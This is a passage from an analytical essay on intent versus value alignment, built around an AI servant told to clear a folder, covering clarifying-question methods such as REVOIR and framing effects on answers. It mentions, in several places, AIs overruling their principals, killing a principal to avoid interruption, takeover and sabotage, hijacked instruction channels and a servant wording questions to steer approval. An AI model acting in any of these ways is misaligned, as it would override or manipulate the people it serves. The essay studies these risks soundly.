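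Herd replied in a comment that he partly agreed. He wrote that following someone's long-term intent is "pretty much incoherent" because people don't have many long-term intentions. He means that the AI should follow only short-term intent, and only where it exists, such as when someone has formed a specific intention. On this view, the manager's ten-year plans for the office are irrelevant to her order about the folder.

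Rogero answered that the same difficulty arises in the short term. If a disgruntled programmer hijacks the channel through which the developers send instructions, an AI that obeys him either can't recognize the intrusion or follows instructions regardless of who sends them. An AI that ignores him must have another way of telling what its developers intend, and that is harder for them to inspect. Rogero thinks that an AI that could detect all such tricks would be hard to distinguish from one aligned in the long term, and would be dangerously competent if it weren't aligned. He also asks where else an AI that can't detect them would misunderstand its developers.

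The hijacking case shows that a servant needs beliefs about who is giving the orders, but not that it has to improve anyone's wants. A bank clerk who refuses a forged cheque needs a view about who signed it, but not about how the account holder ought to spend the money. Rogero is right that the clerk relies on evidence from outside the cheque, and that an AI's evidence of this kind may be hard to inspect. That is a serious safety problem, but a servant could solve it without idealizing what its principal wants.

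### Testing the premises

Ordinary instructions are ambiguous, but many ambiguities make no difference to what the servant does. When one does, the servant can start with whatever every plausible reading requires, instead of immediately judging what was meant or asking. A draft that is five years old and has a newer version counts as "old" in both of the senses the manager might have meant. The servant can delete all such drafts right away and report what remains. This may free enough space for the upload. If it doesn't, the servant still has to choose between judging and asking, as Rogero describes.

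Most of the disagreement is over what "endorse" means. A developer could endorse a reading as soon as she hears it, by saying "Yes, that's what I meant," or only after long reflection on her values. In Rogero's example, a badly designed AI might respond to the order "Optimize this processor" with a scheme to cover the Earth in processors. Nobody who gave that order would need to reflect before rejecting the scheme. The example therefore supports the claim that the AI needs to know what its developers meant, but not the step to extrapolated volition, which requires endorsement after reflection.

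Asking does create new ambiguities, but they may matter less than the old ones. If the manager says to keep the contracts, the servant still doesn't know whether to leave them in the shared folder or move them to another drive, but the contracts survive either way. Someone must still decide when the servant should stop asking, and that may depend on which mistakes the manager would mind.

Conflicts between instructions support Rogero's argument better. His examples include requests to summarize a document without leaving out anything important and to make code both fast and easy to maintain. A principal can settle some conflicts in advance by ranking her instructions, as Herd's standing orders do. But a ranking won't determine how much speed to give up for code that is slightly easier to maintain, and a programmer may have no view until she sees the alternatives. Rogero himself allows the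 AI to recognize an unusual trade-off and ask about it. That requires less than resolving the trade-off, but the AI can't recognize it without some idea of what its developers would care about.

If an AI has several developers, they may not share a single intention. A commenter on Herd's 2025 essay argued that following instructions does little to resolve conflicts between people, and that an AI would need to understand and apply human values to weigh a request's effects on others. Herd accepted that developers might try combining instruction-following with human values. Even if they must, the AI would need values to account for the other people an order affects, not to work out what the speaker meant, so the need would remain if it understood its principal perfectly.

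The demand that the spirit prevail over the letter combines two situations. In one, the person doesn't foresee what her order will do. The manager doesn't know that clearing out the folder will destroy the contracts, and a warning would let her change the order. In the other, she knows the consequences and gives the order anyway. A servant that refuses because she would regret it on reflection is putting the wishes of an idealized manager ahead of those of the actual one. Only the second situation requires extrapolated values, and Herd's good employee would not overrule the boss there. Rogero considers this objection in a footnote, suggesting that perhaps a value-aligned AI overrules the boss and an intent-aligned one does not. He replies that there is no fine line between the two, because the difference is one of degree.

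A commenter on *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, another of Herd's 2024 essays, similarly argues that any AI that follows intent becomes safer and more useful as it gains common sense and gets better at doing what people mean. At the limit, the commenter argues, it serves people's long-term, implicit values.

But working out what people meant is a different task from working out what they would have meant if they had been wiser, and an AI could become perfect at the first without doing the second. The employee in the vacation case could know exactly what the boss wants and still ask first. More common sense leads to extrapolated volition only if the designers also let the AI act on what it knows about people's wishes without permission. The two tasks are distinct even if differences of degree make it hard to say exactly where one becomes the other.

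### Three questions about one order

To find where idealizing begins, it helps to separate three questions that people often run together when they ask what someone intended.

| Question | What the servant imagines changing about the manager | Answer about the contracts | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she mean? | Nothing | Depends on what she had in mind, and may be missing | Evidence about her situation and past use of the words, or her own account |
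| What would she say if asked now? | Someone puts a question to her | Depends on the question | Ask her |
| What would she say if informed? | She also knows what the folder contains | Keep them | Tell her, then ask |

A servant can work out what the manager meant without idealizing her. Suppose she calls the shared folder "the projects folder" by mistake, though another folder has that name. A servant that clears out the shared folder departs from her words to follow an intention she already had. Similarly, if the servant knows that last week she used "old" for files with newer versions, it has evidence of what she means by the word now. A designer can defend this inference by pointing to facts about the manager as she is, so it does not meet the third condition of the test for hidden idealization choices.

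Whether interpretation idealizes a speaker depends on how the interpreter uses the assumption that she is sensible, although someone might object that interpretation always makes her a little better than she is. The servant may decide that the manager meant only files that had been replaced, because no sensible person would order her own contracts destroyed. If the servant treats this assumption as evidence about what managers usually want, then learning that this manager is careless will make it less sure of its reading. But if it chooses the most sensible reading whatever it learns about her, it is working out what a better manager would have meant. A designer could test which kind of servant she has built by giving it strong evidence that its principal really does mean something foolish.

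A servant can find out what the manager would say now without idealizing her if it actually asks. If it only predicts her answer, it must imagine a particular question. If it imagines asking "Do you want me to delete everything more than two years old?", it may correctly predict a yes, because she still doesn't remember the contracts. If it imagines asking "Should I delete the signed contracts?", it will predict a no. Both predictions are accurate, but the servant would delete the contracts if it acted on the first.

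Idealizing can begin unnoticed with the choice of question. If every fair question would get the same answer from the manager, predicting that answer adds nothing to what she wants. But if the answer depends on the question, the choice of question changes what the servant does, and the manager hasn't made that choice. A designer will probably choose the question that mentions the contracts because the manager would want someone to remind her of them. This choice relies on what she would want with better information, so it meets all three conditions of the test.

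Asking what the manager would say if she were informed is explicitly a form of idealization, but the servant can often inform her and get her actual answer instead of imagining it. It can tell her that the folder contains three signed contracts with no other copies, then wait for her reply. It can't give her the week of undisturbed reflection in the earlier example, because her upload is due this afternoon.

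### Cases the speaker never thought about

The hardest cases for this approach are those where the speaker had no intention on the point at issue. It is easy to mistake other cases for these, because an intention can be general. A person who says "Invite everyone on the list" means every guest on it, including people whose names she couldn't recall. In the same way, the manager's order can cover an old draft she has never seen, and the servant doesn't need her to have thought about each file separately.

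The contracts are different, even if the manager did use "old" to refer to age. She wanted to get rid of the old files and believed they were the same files the office no longer needed, so she never had to choose between the two descriptions. The contracts fit only one of them, and even a complete record of her thoughts when she gave the order might not show whether she meant to include the contracts.

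We add to the manager's original intention if we say she meant only the unneeded files on the grounds that she would say so as soon as someone mentioned the contracts. That treats what she would say once informed as what she meant all along. It may be the right thing to do, and judges do something similar when they repair an absurd statute.

The project notes leave even more open, because the manager wanted them out of the folder but never considered whether they should go to an archive. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to new cases, although people still care how it is done and may not understand which way they prefer. For example, people who start with the same values may reach different verdicts when they try to extend their existing moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith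 wants AIs to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection, so he openly accepts idealization in such cases. He also acknowledges that different people might endorse different ways of extending the same concept.

Herd's reply to Rogero suggests a stricter policy, in which the servant follows an intention only where one exists. Under this policy, the servant has no instruction about the notes, so it should leave them alone or ask. The policy is coherent and will usually be good enough in an office, but it works badly when something must happen before anyone can answer. A reviewer of Herd's 2024 essay compares his design with Max Harms's proposal for an AI whose only goal is to remain correctable by its principal. As the reviewer understands them, Herd's AI doesn't react to dangers that develop too fast for the principal to give instructions, while Harms's AI guesses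 what the principal would want. The reviewer would prefer Harms's version in a critical conflict between AIs. A designer who agrees has a good reason to let the servant guess, but the servant would then be acting on an intention its principal never formed.

### How much error an instruction-following servant can tolerate

Rogero also argues that an AI which stops short of extrapolated volition will eventually fail. How worrying this is depends on what happens when the AI misunderstands someone. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), argues that following instructions leaves more room for error than pursuing a complete set of values. He accepts that an AI which optimized the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values could produce a nearly worthless world, but he doesn't think anyone needs to build such an AI. Image classifiers can be reliable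 enough to use even though they make some mistakes no human would. Similarly, he suggests, an AI's understanding of its instructions only has to be good enough for the situations it will actually face.

Part of Carlsmith's case depends on how the AI uses its instructions, which he compares to how a person follows a rule against lying. That person refuses to lie now, even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later, because the rule applies to the present action. Similarly, the AI should check whether each available action follows the instructions, rather than try to maximize the number of instructions it follows over time. It would therefore accept an order to shut down, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. If developers could train an AI to work this way, it would avoid Herd's problem with the coffee, since fetching the coffee after an order to stop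 wouldn't follow the instructions.

Carlsmith admits that rules about actions can fail when an AI is also pursuing a distant outcome. The AI may obey the wording of a restriction but find a harmful route it doesn't cover. For example, a servant told to free up space without deleting any contracts might move the contracts to an account that the company will close next week. He also accepts that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power over people.

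Most of the worst behaviour is easier to classify. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that sabotage, harming people and attempts to take over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. Developers could also have instruction-following AIs search the instructions for gaps before relying on them. In some difficult cases, whatever makes the case difficult also lowers the stakes. If someone values life, and it is unclear whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, the features that make it unclear may also make the pattern less valuable to them. The manager's contracts are a small-scale counterexample, because it is unclear whether she meant to include them and losing them would be costly. Carlsmith makes an exception for questions such as what counts as manipulation, where a subtle mistake could have very high stakes.

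Herd tolerates error for a different reason. He argues that an approximate understanding is enough because the principal can ask the AI to explain how it interprets her instructions, correct it, or shut it down. In 2024, he estimated that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, but cited no measurement. His argument assumes that AI capabilities grow slowly enough for people to notice mistakes and respond. It also assumes that the principal can recognize the mistakes, but the manager is unlikely to notice that the contracts are missing until she needs them.

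The computer scientist Boaz Barak sets a higher standard in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He wants AIs that do their best to follow "not just the words but our intent, in all situations", and that report faithfully on their reasoning and actions. Their sole goal would be maximum obedience. Herd's essay warns that an AI that took such a goal to an extreme might kill its principal once she had given her first instruction, to prevent any interruption. Carlsmith likewise expects concepts to be more reliable if the AI isn't trying to maximize them, because maximizing tends to push them towards strange cases.

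Barak doesn't think that obedient AIs need an inherent love of humanity, but he does require them to "reasonably generalize our intent into new situations". The servant has to do this with the contracts and the notes, and Barak leaves it to others to say which generalizations are reasonable. He compares progress on obedience with cryptography, where a longer key can make an attacker's chance of success as small as anyone likes, though he acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI reliability will improve as efficiently. There is also a fact about whether an attacker has broken a code, but if the manager had no intention about the notes, there may be no fact about whether the servant has generalized the manager's intent correctly.

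Barak worries less about total failure than about an AI that follows intent well enough for companies to deploy it widely, then fails in cases they discover too late. He also worries about too much obedience. He mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false, and doubts that governments would willingly deploy an AI that might disobey orders as Petrov did. One of his remedies is to require AIs used in government to put the constitution and other laws first. Such an AI could refuse an illegal order it understood perfectly, without claiming that the official would want something different on reflection.

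## Deciding when to ask a clarifying question

A servant that isn't sure what its manager meant can ask her. But each question takes up her time, and if it asks about every file, she still has to do most of the work. It therefore needs a rule for when to ask. The standard rule weighs how much an answer is likely to improve the outcome against the burden the question places on her, so someone has to put numbers on both.

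### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from acting after an answer instead of before it, a measure that the decision theorist Ronald Howard set out in 1966. A servant should ask when this value is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose the servant has to decide about the former colleague's project notes. On reading A, the manager wants them deleted with everything else. On reading B, she wants them kept and would find room for her upload elsewhere. The servant gives reading A a probability of 0.8 and reading B 0.2. Acting on the right reading is worth 10, and asking costs 5 because she is busy. Her answer would settle which reading is right. (The example leaves aside keeping the notes without asking, which would probably cost her the upload.)

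If a wrong deletion counts as −30, deleting the notes now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. Asking first is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the servant should ask. If a wrong deletion counts as −5, deleting now is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. Asking is still worth 5, so the servant should delete the notes without asking. The value of information is 8 in the first case and 3 in the second, and only the first exceeds the 5 subtracted for asking. The servant should switch from deleting to asking when a wrong deletion counts as worse than −15.

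Both losses could be accurate predictions about the same manager. The −5 is how annoyed she would be to hear this afternoon, with a deadline approaching, that the notes were gone. The −30 is how much she would regret the deletion in three months, when someone restarts the project. Even the −5 is hypothetical, because nobody has told her about the deletion, so the designer has to decide which conditions to judge her reaction under. That decision changes what the servant does, and the manager hasn't made it. The designer can defend it only by saying which version of her reaction deserves more weight, which makes it a hidden idealization choice even if the designer picks the −5.

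A designer can sometimes avoid having to choose the size of the loss from a mistake herself. If the firm keeps records of what it costs to redo lost work, she can use that figure. The manager could also set the loss, although a number given in a hurry will probably be less reliable.

How confident the servant should be before it acts without asking depends on the loss from a mistake. With the values above, if a wrong deletion counts as −30, the servant should ask whenever it is less than 87.5% sure. If a wrong deletion counts as −5, it should ask whenever it is less than about 67% sure. Designs in which the servant simply asks until it is confident enough therefore also assume a value for the loss. A designer who tells it to ask below 85% has in effect set the loss at about −23, perhaps without noticing.

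Another approach is to ask the question expected to reduce the servant's uncertainty most. The uncertainty about the notes is about 0.72 bits, however bad it would be to lose them. If the servant also has no idea whether the manager wants its final report as a list or a table, that uncertainty is one bit, so this approach would favour asking about the report. The value of information would favour asking about the notes if losing them mattered, because an answer is valuable only if it could lead the servant to do something better.

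### How REVOIR estimates the value of a question

The manager's servant started with two readings and a probability for each, but a real assistant has only the request. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model supply the rest. Their method, REVOIR, needs no extra training and works in four steps:

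1. **Intent hypotheses.** The language model proposes several readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR scales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
2. **Simulated user.** The model proposes several questions. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer if each reading were true, and REVOIR updates the probabilities after each predicted answer.
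3. **Reward model.** The model drafts what it would do now and what it would do after each predicted answer. It then scores these drafts against the readings, and REVOIR averages the scores by probability.
4. **Decision.** REVOIR subtracts the costs and asks its best question only if that comes out ahead of acting immediately. After a real answer, it goes through the steps again.

The manager's order might mean "delete everything more than two years old", "delete superseded drafts" or "free enough space for the upload". REVOIR would estimate the value of asking "Should I delete the project notes?" by simulating her reply under each reading, planning the deletions that would follow, and scoring them.

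The calculation looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useless alone but would lead to a good second one, a limitation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. REVOIR also treats the exchange as an assistance game, a formal model in which servant and principal share a reward function that only the principal knows. In this model, the user's intent exists before the conversation begins, and questions only reveal it. But if the manager has never thought about the notes, a question may prompt her to form a new intention.

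### How REVOIR performed

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The language model GPT-4o-mini played a user who knew the intended meaning, and an automated judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several other methods. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting, and one variant takes a majority vote among many ReAct attempts. A threshold method asks questions until its uncertainty is low enough. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, without considering whether they would improve the assistant's answer. The table gives results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, first for conversations that ended with the assistant's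 answer and then for those where the user could correct it. REVOIR and REIGN apply no penalty to messages within a word budget, so a larger budget reduces the penalty for asking.

| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Vote among 20 ReAct attempts | 5.6 | 0.56 | 7.2 | 0.55 |
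| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |

On this model, REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Its scores are close to those of the other methods. The vote among 20 attempts scores slightly higher where corrections are impossible, but that method processes more than three times as much text. REVOIR outperformed the ReAct methods more clearly with two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't make it better at deciding when to ask. At reasoning settings above low, it asked very few questions and seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

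However, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had more than minimal time to reason, it did better by answering directly than by using any method that involved questions. It tended to cover several meanings in one reply, for example by listing the actors who played Santa in each version. This was a good strategy because the judge didn't mark answers down for length. It works when the user wants information, but not when the AI must choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting the notes or keeping them.

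Allowing corrections changes the calculation because acting can then reveal what the user wanted. Suppose the servant moves the notes to a recycle bin, and the manager will notice any mistake and can correct it, which lowers the value of the result by 5. Acting first is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 9, against 5 for asking, because she spends time only if the servant was wrong. REVOIR likewise asked fewer questions at every budget when corrections were available, and its total of questions and corrections also fell at all but the smallest budget. The total rose for every other method in the table that asked questions. The calculation would be wrong if the manager didn't notice that the notes were missing until the bin had been emptied.

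The second test, ADAPT, uses a text simulation of a household in which an assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first", and is scored on the share of preferences it satisfies. Running on Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR scored 51.5% with users in the benchmark's training group and 49.5% with new users. An assistant that always asks scored about the same but asked about eleven times as many questions. Adding the training users' preferences to the prompt as examples raised REVOIR's scores to 58.8% and 56.0%. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in these tasks scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. The examples helped even with new users, presumably because people's tastes overlap, so part of REVOIR's success comes from something like a majoritarian default.

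Both tests used simulated users. In a small check of the first test, nine people read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdict matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that six of the other ten rejected answers seemed satisfactory but conflicted with the question's intended meaning. Real people might therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated user did, perhaps because they don't notice what is wrong.

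### What the user does not supply

A person who uses REVOIR provides a request, answers and perhaps corrections. The language model and the designers provide almost everything else.

| Component | Who supplies it | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Possible readings | The language model; the designers decide how many and tell it to merge those with the same answer | The request and answers |
| Probability of each reading | The language model's scores | The request and answers |
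| Possible questions | The language model | None |
| Predicted replies | The language model, with the designers' prompt | None |
| Value of each outcome | The designers' scoring rule, which the language model applies in the first test | Preferences in the household test, but not their relative importance |
| Cost of asking | The designers in both tests | A user could set it |
| Chance of a correction | The designers' formula, one minus the probability of the likeliest reading | None |
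| Number of questions to look ahead | The designers, who chose one | None |

Most of the language model's contributions are predictions about the user as they are. These may be wrong, but what the user says later can show that, so they don't count as idealization. The value of each outcome, however, is set by assumption. The household score gives every preference the same weight, so putting ordinary milk in an allergic person's coffee counts no more than serving drinks late. This is a reasonable simplification in a benchmark. In a product, designers who kept it would have to ask users how much each preference matters or argue that users would accept equal weights if they thought about it.

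The manager's case is even harder to fit into REVOIR. In its formal model, the reward for an outcome can't fall below zero, so destroying the notes would score no worse than achieving nothing. A designer could enter the −30 as a penalty, since the model allows penalties for wrong actions. But the question-answering test applied a penalty only for words, and the household test applied a flat penalty of 0.0005 per question on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1.

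Designers can also train a model to decide when to ask without calculating the value of an answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) do this with CIGAsk, a method described in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. CIGAsk rewards correct final answers, and it rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. The training data also labels each query as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

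One of the datasets contains questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The larger trained model asked a clarifying question on about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. The same base model, prompted with ReAct to decide for itself whether to ask, did so on about 33% and 41%. Training helped, but only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so in every hundred queries the trained model would ask questions on about 14 ambiguous queries and 22 clear ones. The 0.3 penalties also don't vary with the stakes, so missing an ambiguity is penalized the same whether the figure is for a casual reader or a tax return.

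### How timing affects the value of an answer

The answer to a clarifying question usually loses value as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 task variants, each with some information removed from its instructions. They supplied the missing information at the start of some runs, partway through others, and never in the rest. The partway points ranged from 10% to 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent needed. They made more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and added DeepSeek V3.2 on one of three benchmarks. Newer models may behave differently.

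The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that require software tools. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as the output format | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
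| Input, such as where to find the data | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal was very useful at 10% but lost most of its value by 30%. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models produced a different format unless someone corrected them. When the correction came at 50%, two of the three models had to throw away several steps and start again, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, probably because the models could find some of it by searching.

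Gulati and colleagues attribute the pattern to how committed the agent already is. If C is the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing information, an answer is worth at most its starting value times (1 − C). In the −30 case, the manager's answer is worth 8 at the start. Once three-eighths of the servant's actions depend on its guess, the answer is worth at most 5, so a question with a penalty of 5 can no longer produce a net gain. The value can also fall much faster than this limit, because the manager's answer can't save the notes if the servant has already destroyed them, even in its second action. The servant should therefore look through the folder first, which does no damage and may answer some of its questions, and ask before it deletes anything it can't restore.

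The results only partly support the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint does worse than never supplying it. This was true of inputs on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, supplying goal information 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the timing of goal information made no clear difference because the agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas come from only 18 task-model pairs.

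In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, three of the models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information. Every task was in fact missing something, so asking in half of them doesn't seem excessive, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. They also conclude that no model asked at the best time. For goals, however, they base the best time mainly on results from MCP-Atlas, and these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where timing had made no clear difference.

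### When to stop asking

If every answer brings new ambiguities, as Rogero points out, the servant could keep asking forever. The value of information provides a stopping rule, because the servant should stop when even the best remaining question would lower the payoff by more than its answer is worth. It also limits how many questions the servant should expect to ask. Suppose that knowing everything relevant would be worth V more than acting now, and that asking each question lowers the payoff by c. The expected gains from all the questions together can't exceed V, and the servant asks a question only if it expects to gain more than c from it, so it should expect to ask fewer than V/c questions. In the −30 case V is 8 and c is 5, so the limit is 1.6. If c were 1, the limit would be 8.

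This argument assumes that the servant has already allowed for every reading an answer might raise. If the manager replies "ask Priya first, some of that is hers", she introduces a possibility the servant hadn't considered, and more may be at stake than before. REVOIR's language model can propose new readings after each answer, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also set a maximum number of questions per conversation, and Li and colleagues allow three during training.

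The servant may have little doubt left when it stops asking and acts on its own interpretation. Suppose the manager's answer leaves the servant 95% sure that it should delete the notes. If a mistaken deletion counts as −30, deleting them is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8. A perfectly clear second answer would add only 2, so the servant should stop asking. If it were equally sure about deleting the only copy of a contract, and that mistake counted as −200, a second answer would add 10.5 and the servant should ask again. Where the regress ends therefore depends on the same losses as the first decision to ask, including any choice the designer made between present annoyance and later regret.

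Sometimes the user's answer doesn't resolve the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's model of the user didn't account for. Even when a fifth of the replies were like this, REVOIR did about as well as its rivals or better. But such a reply can mean two things. If the manager is distracted, she has told the servant nothing about the notes, and in the −30 case it should ask again as long as it expects a real answer next time. If she means that either result is acceptable, the servant has permission to delete the notes. Most people would probably take the reply as permission. A designer who has the servant ask again anyway, because the manager would care if she were paying attention, is idealizing her.

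### How often a learner must ask to avoid catastrophe

All these calculations require an estimate of how bad a mistake would be. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that has no such estimate. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, but the learner never observes that chance. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in all the rounds, so a learner that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only about a 37% chance of getting through them all.

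Plaut, Zhu and Russell's first theorem covers a learner that asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that falls towards zero. In the worst case, catastrophe becomes nearly certain as the number of rounds grows, even though the mentor would have avoided it every time. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many sections and make the right action in each independent of the others, so the learner can't use help from one section in another. A learner that asks too rarely never gets help in most sections, so it has to guess and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the learner makes so many that catastrophe becomes almost inevitable.

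The second theorem applies when the mentor's behaviour has a pattern that can be learned. The learner can then reduce the share of rounds in which it asks questions toward zero, while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. It mostly follows what it has learned, but asks whenever the current situation differs too much from those in which the mentor has shown it the action it is considering. Gulati and colleagues cite this work as proof that an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe, but that describes only the first theorem.

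The positive result needs several assumptions:

- The learner knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this set is simple enough to learn by standard measures of complexity. Under the weaker of the two measures, the situations also can't be concentrated too heavily on a few cases.
- An action that the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss of safety grows at most in proportion to the distance between them.
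- The learner can tell how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

The last two assumptions are hard to meet for the manager's servant. A signed contract and a superseded draft of it may have nearly the same name, date and text, so a crude measure of distance would treat them as the same case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as alike, and the learner would need a better measure.

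The share of rounds with a question may also fall very slowly. In the 2025 paper's version of the theorem, the upper bound on this share is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. A learner might need less help in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

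Plaut and colleagues extend the positive result to learners that must also perform well when some actions are irreversible. Without help, such a learner may have no way to tell which of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and which leads to low rewards forever. With a mentor, and under similar assumptions, the learner's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero.

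This approach avoids some of the choices that REVOIR requires. The mentor's answer is an action to copy, so the learner doesn't have to interpret a sentence. The learner never sees the risks, so the 2024 guarantee holds for every pattern of risks that fits the assumptions, and nobody has to choose between −30 and −5. But Plaut and colleagues treat performance and the number of questions as separate goals, and say in a footnote that it is unclear how to trade one off against the other. An office servant works for a limited time, so its designer has to decide how many interruptions a given reduction in risk is worth, which again depends on how much the manager would mind a mistake.

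The guarantees also compare the learner only with its mentor. If the servant asked the manager to show it what to do with a five-year-old file, she might well delete the file without opening it. A servant that copied her would destroy the contracts but make no mistake by the standard of these theorems.

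## How a question is worded, and what counts as the answer

Asking the manager works as planned only if she already has an answer that a neutral question would bring out. In that case, the servant's wording only has to be clear to her. But if her answer depends on the wording, whoever writes the question partly decides what she ends up wanting.

### Evidence that wording changes answers

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 152 students a choice between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Other students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there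 was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first programme.

No student saw both versions, so the experiment didn't show that any individual's answers were inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, the difference of 50 percentage points means that at least half of the students would have chosen the certain outcome under the first wording and the gamble under the second. The rest may have chosen the same option under either wording. A servant that wanted approval for the certain programme could more than triple its chances by describing the outcomes in terms of people saved.

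The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect arises largely because people may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem in *Exactly*, on the research blog Data Colada, and concluded that the effect persists when the wording is precise. Klein et al. included it among thirteen published effects that many laboratories retested, and it appeared again, though more weakly than in the original study. The project's main report, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, concludes that replication depends more on the effect itself than on the sample or setting.

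The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people compared a bet with a good chance of a modest prize to one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the first bet but asked a higher price to sell the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that these preference reversals would vanish under better controls and with real money at stake, but reported in 1979 that they persisted.

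Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe two more cases with real goods. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups would leave with either a mug or money. In the other case, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. A servant can therefore affect an answer by choosing when to ask.

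The order of questions also affects moral judgements. In one dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In another, someone must push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they considered the push first. Professional philosophers showed the same effect, and in a later study, encouraging them to reflect didn't remove it. This counts against the idea that more reflection will reveal a settled view.

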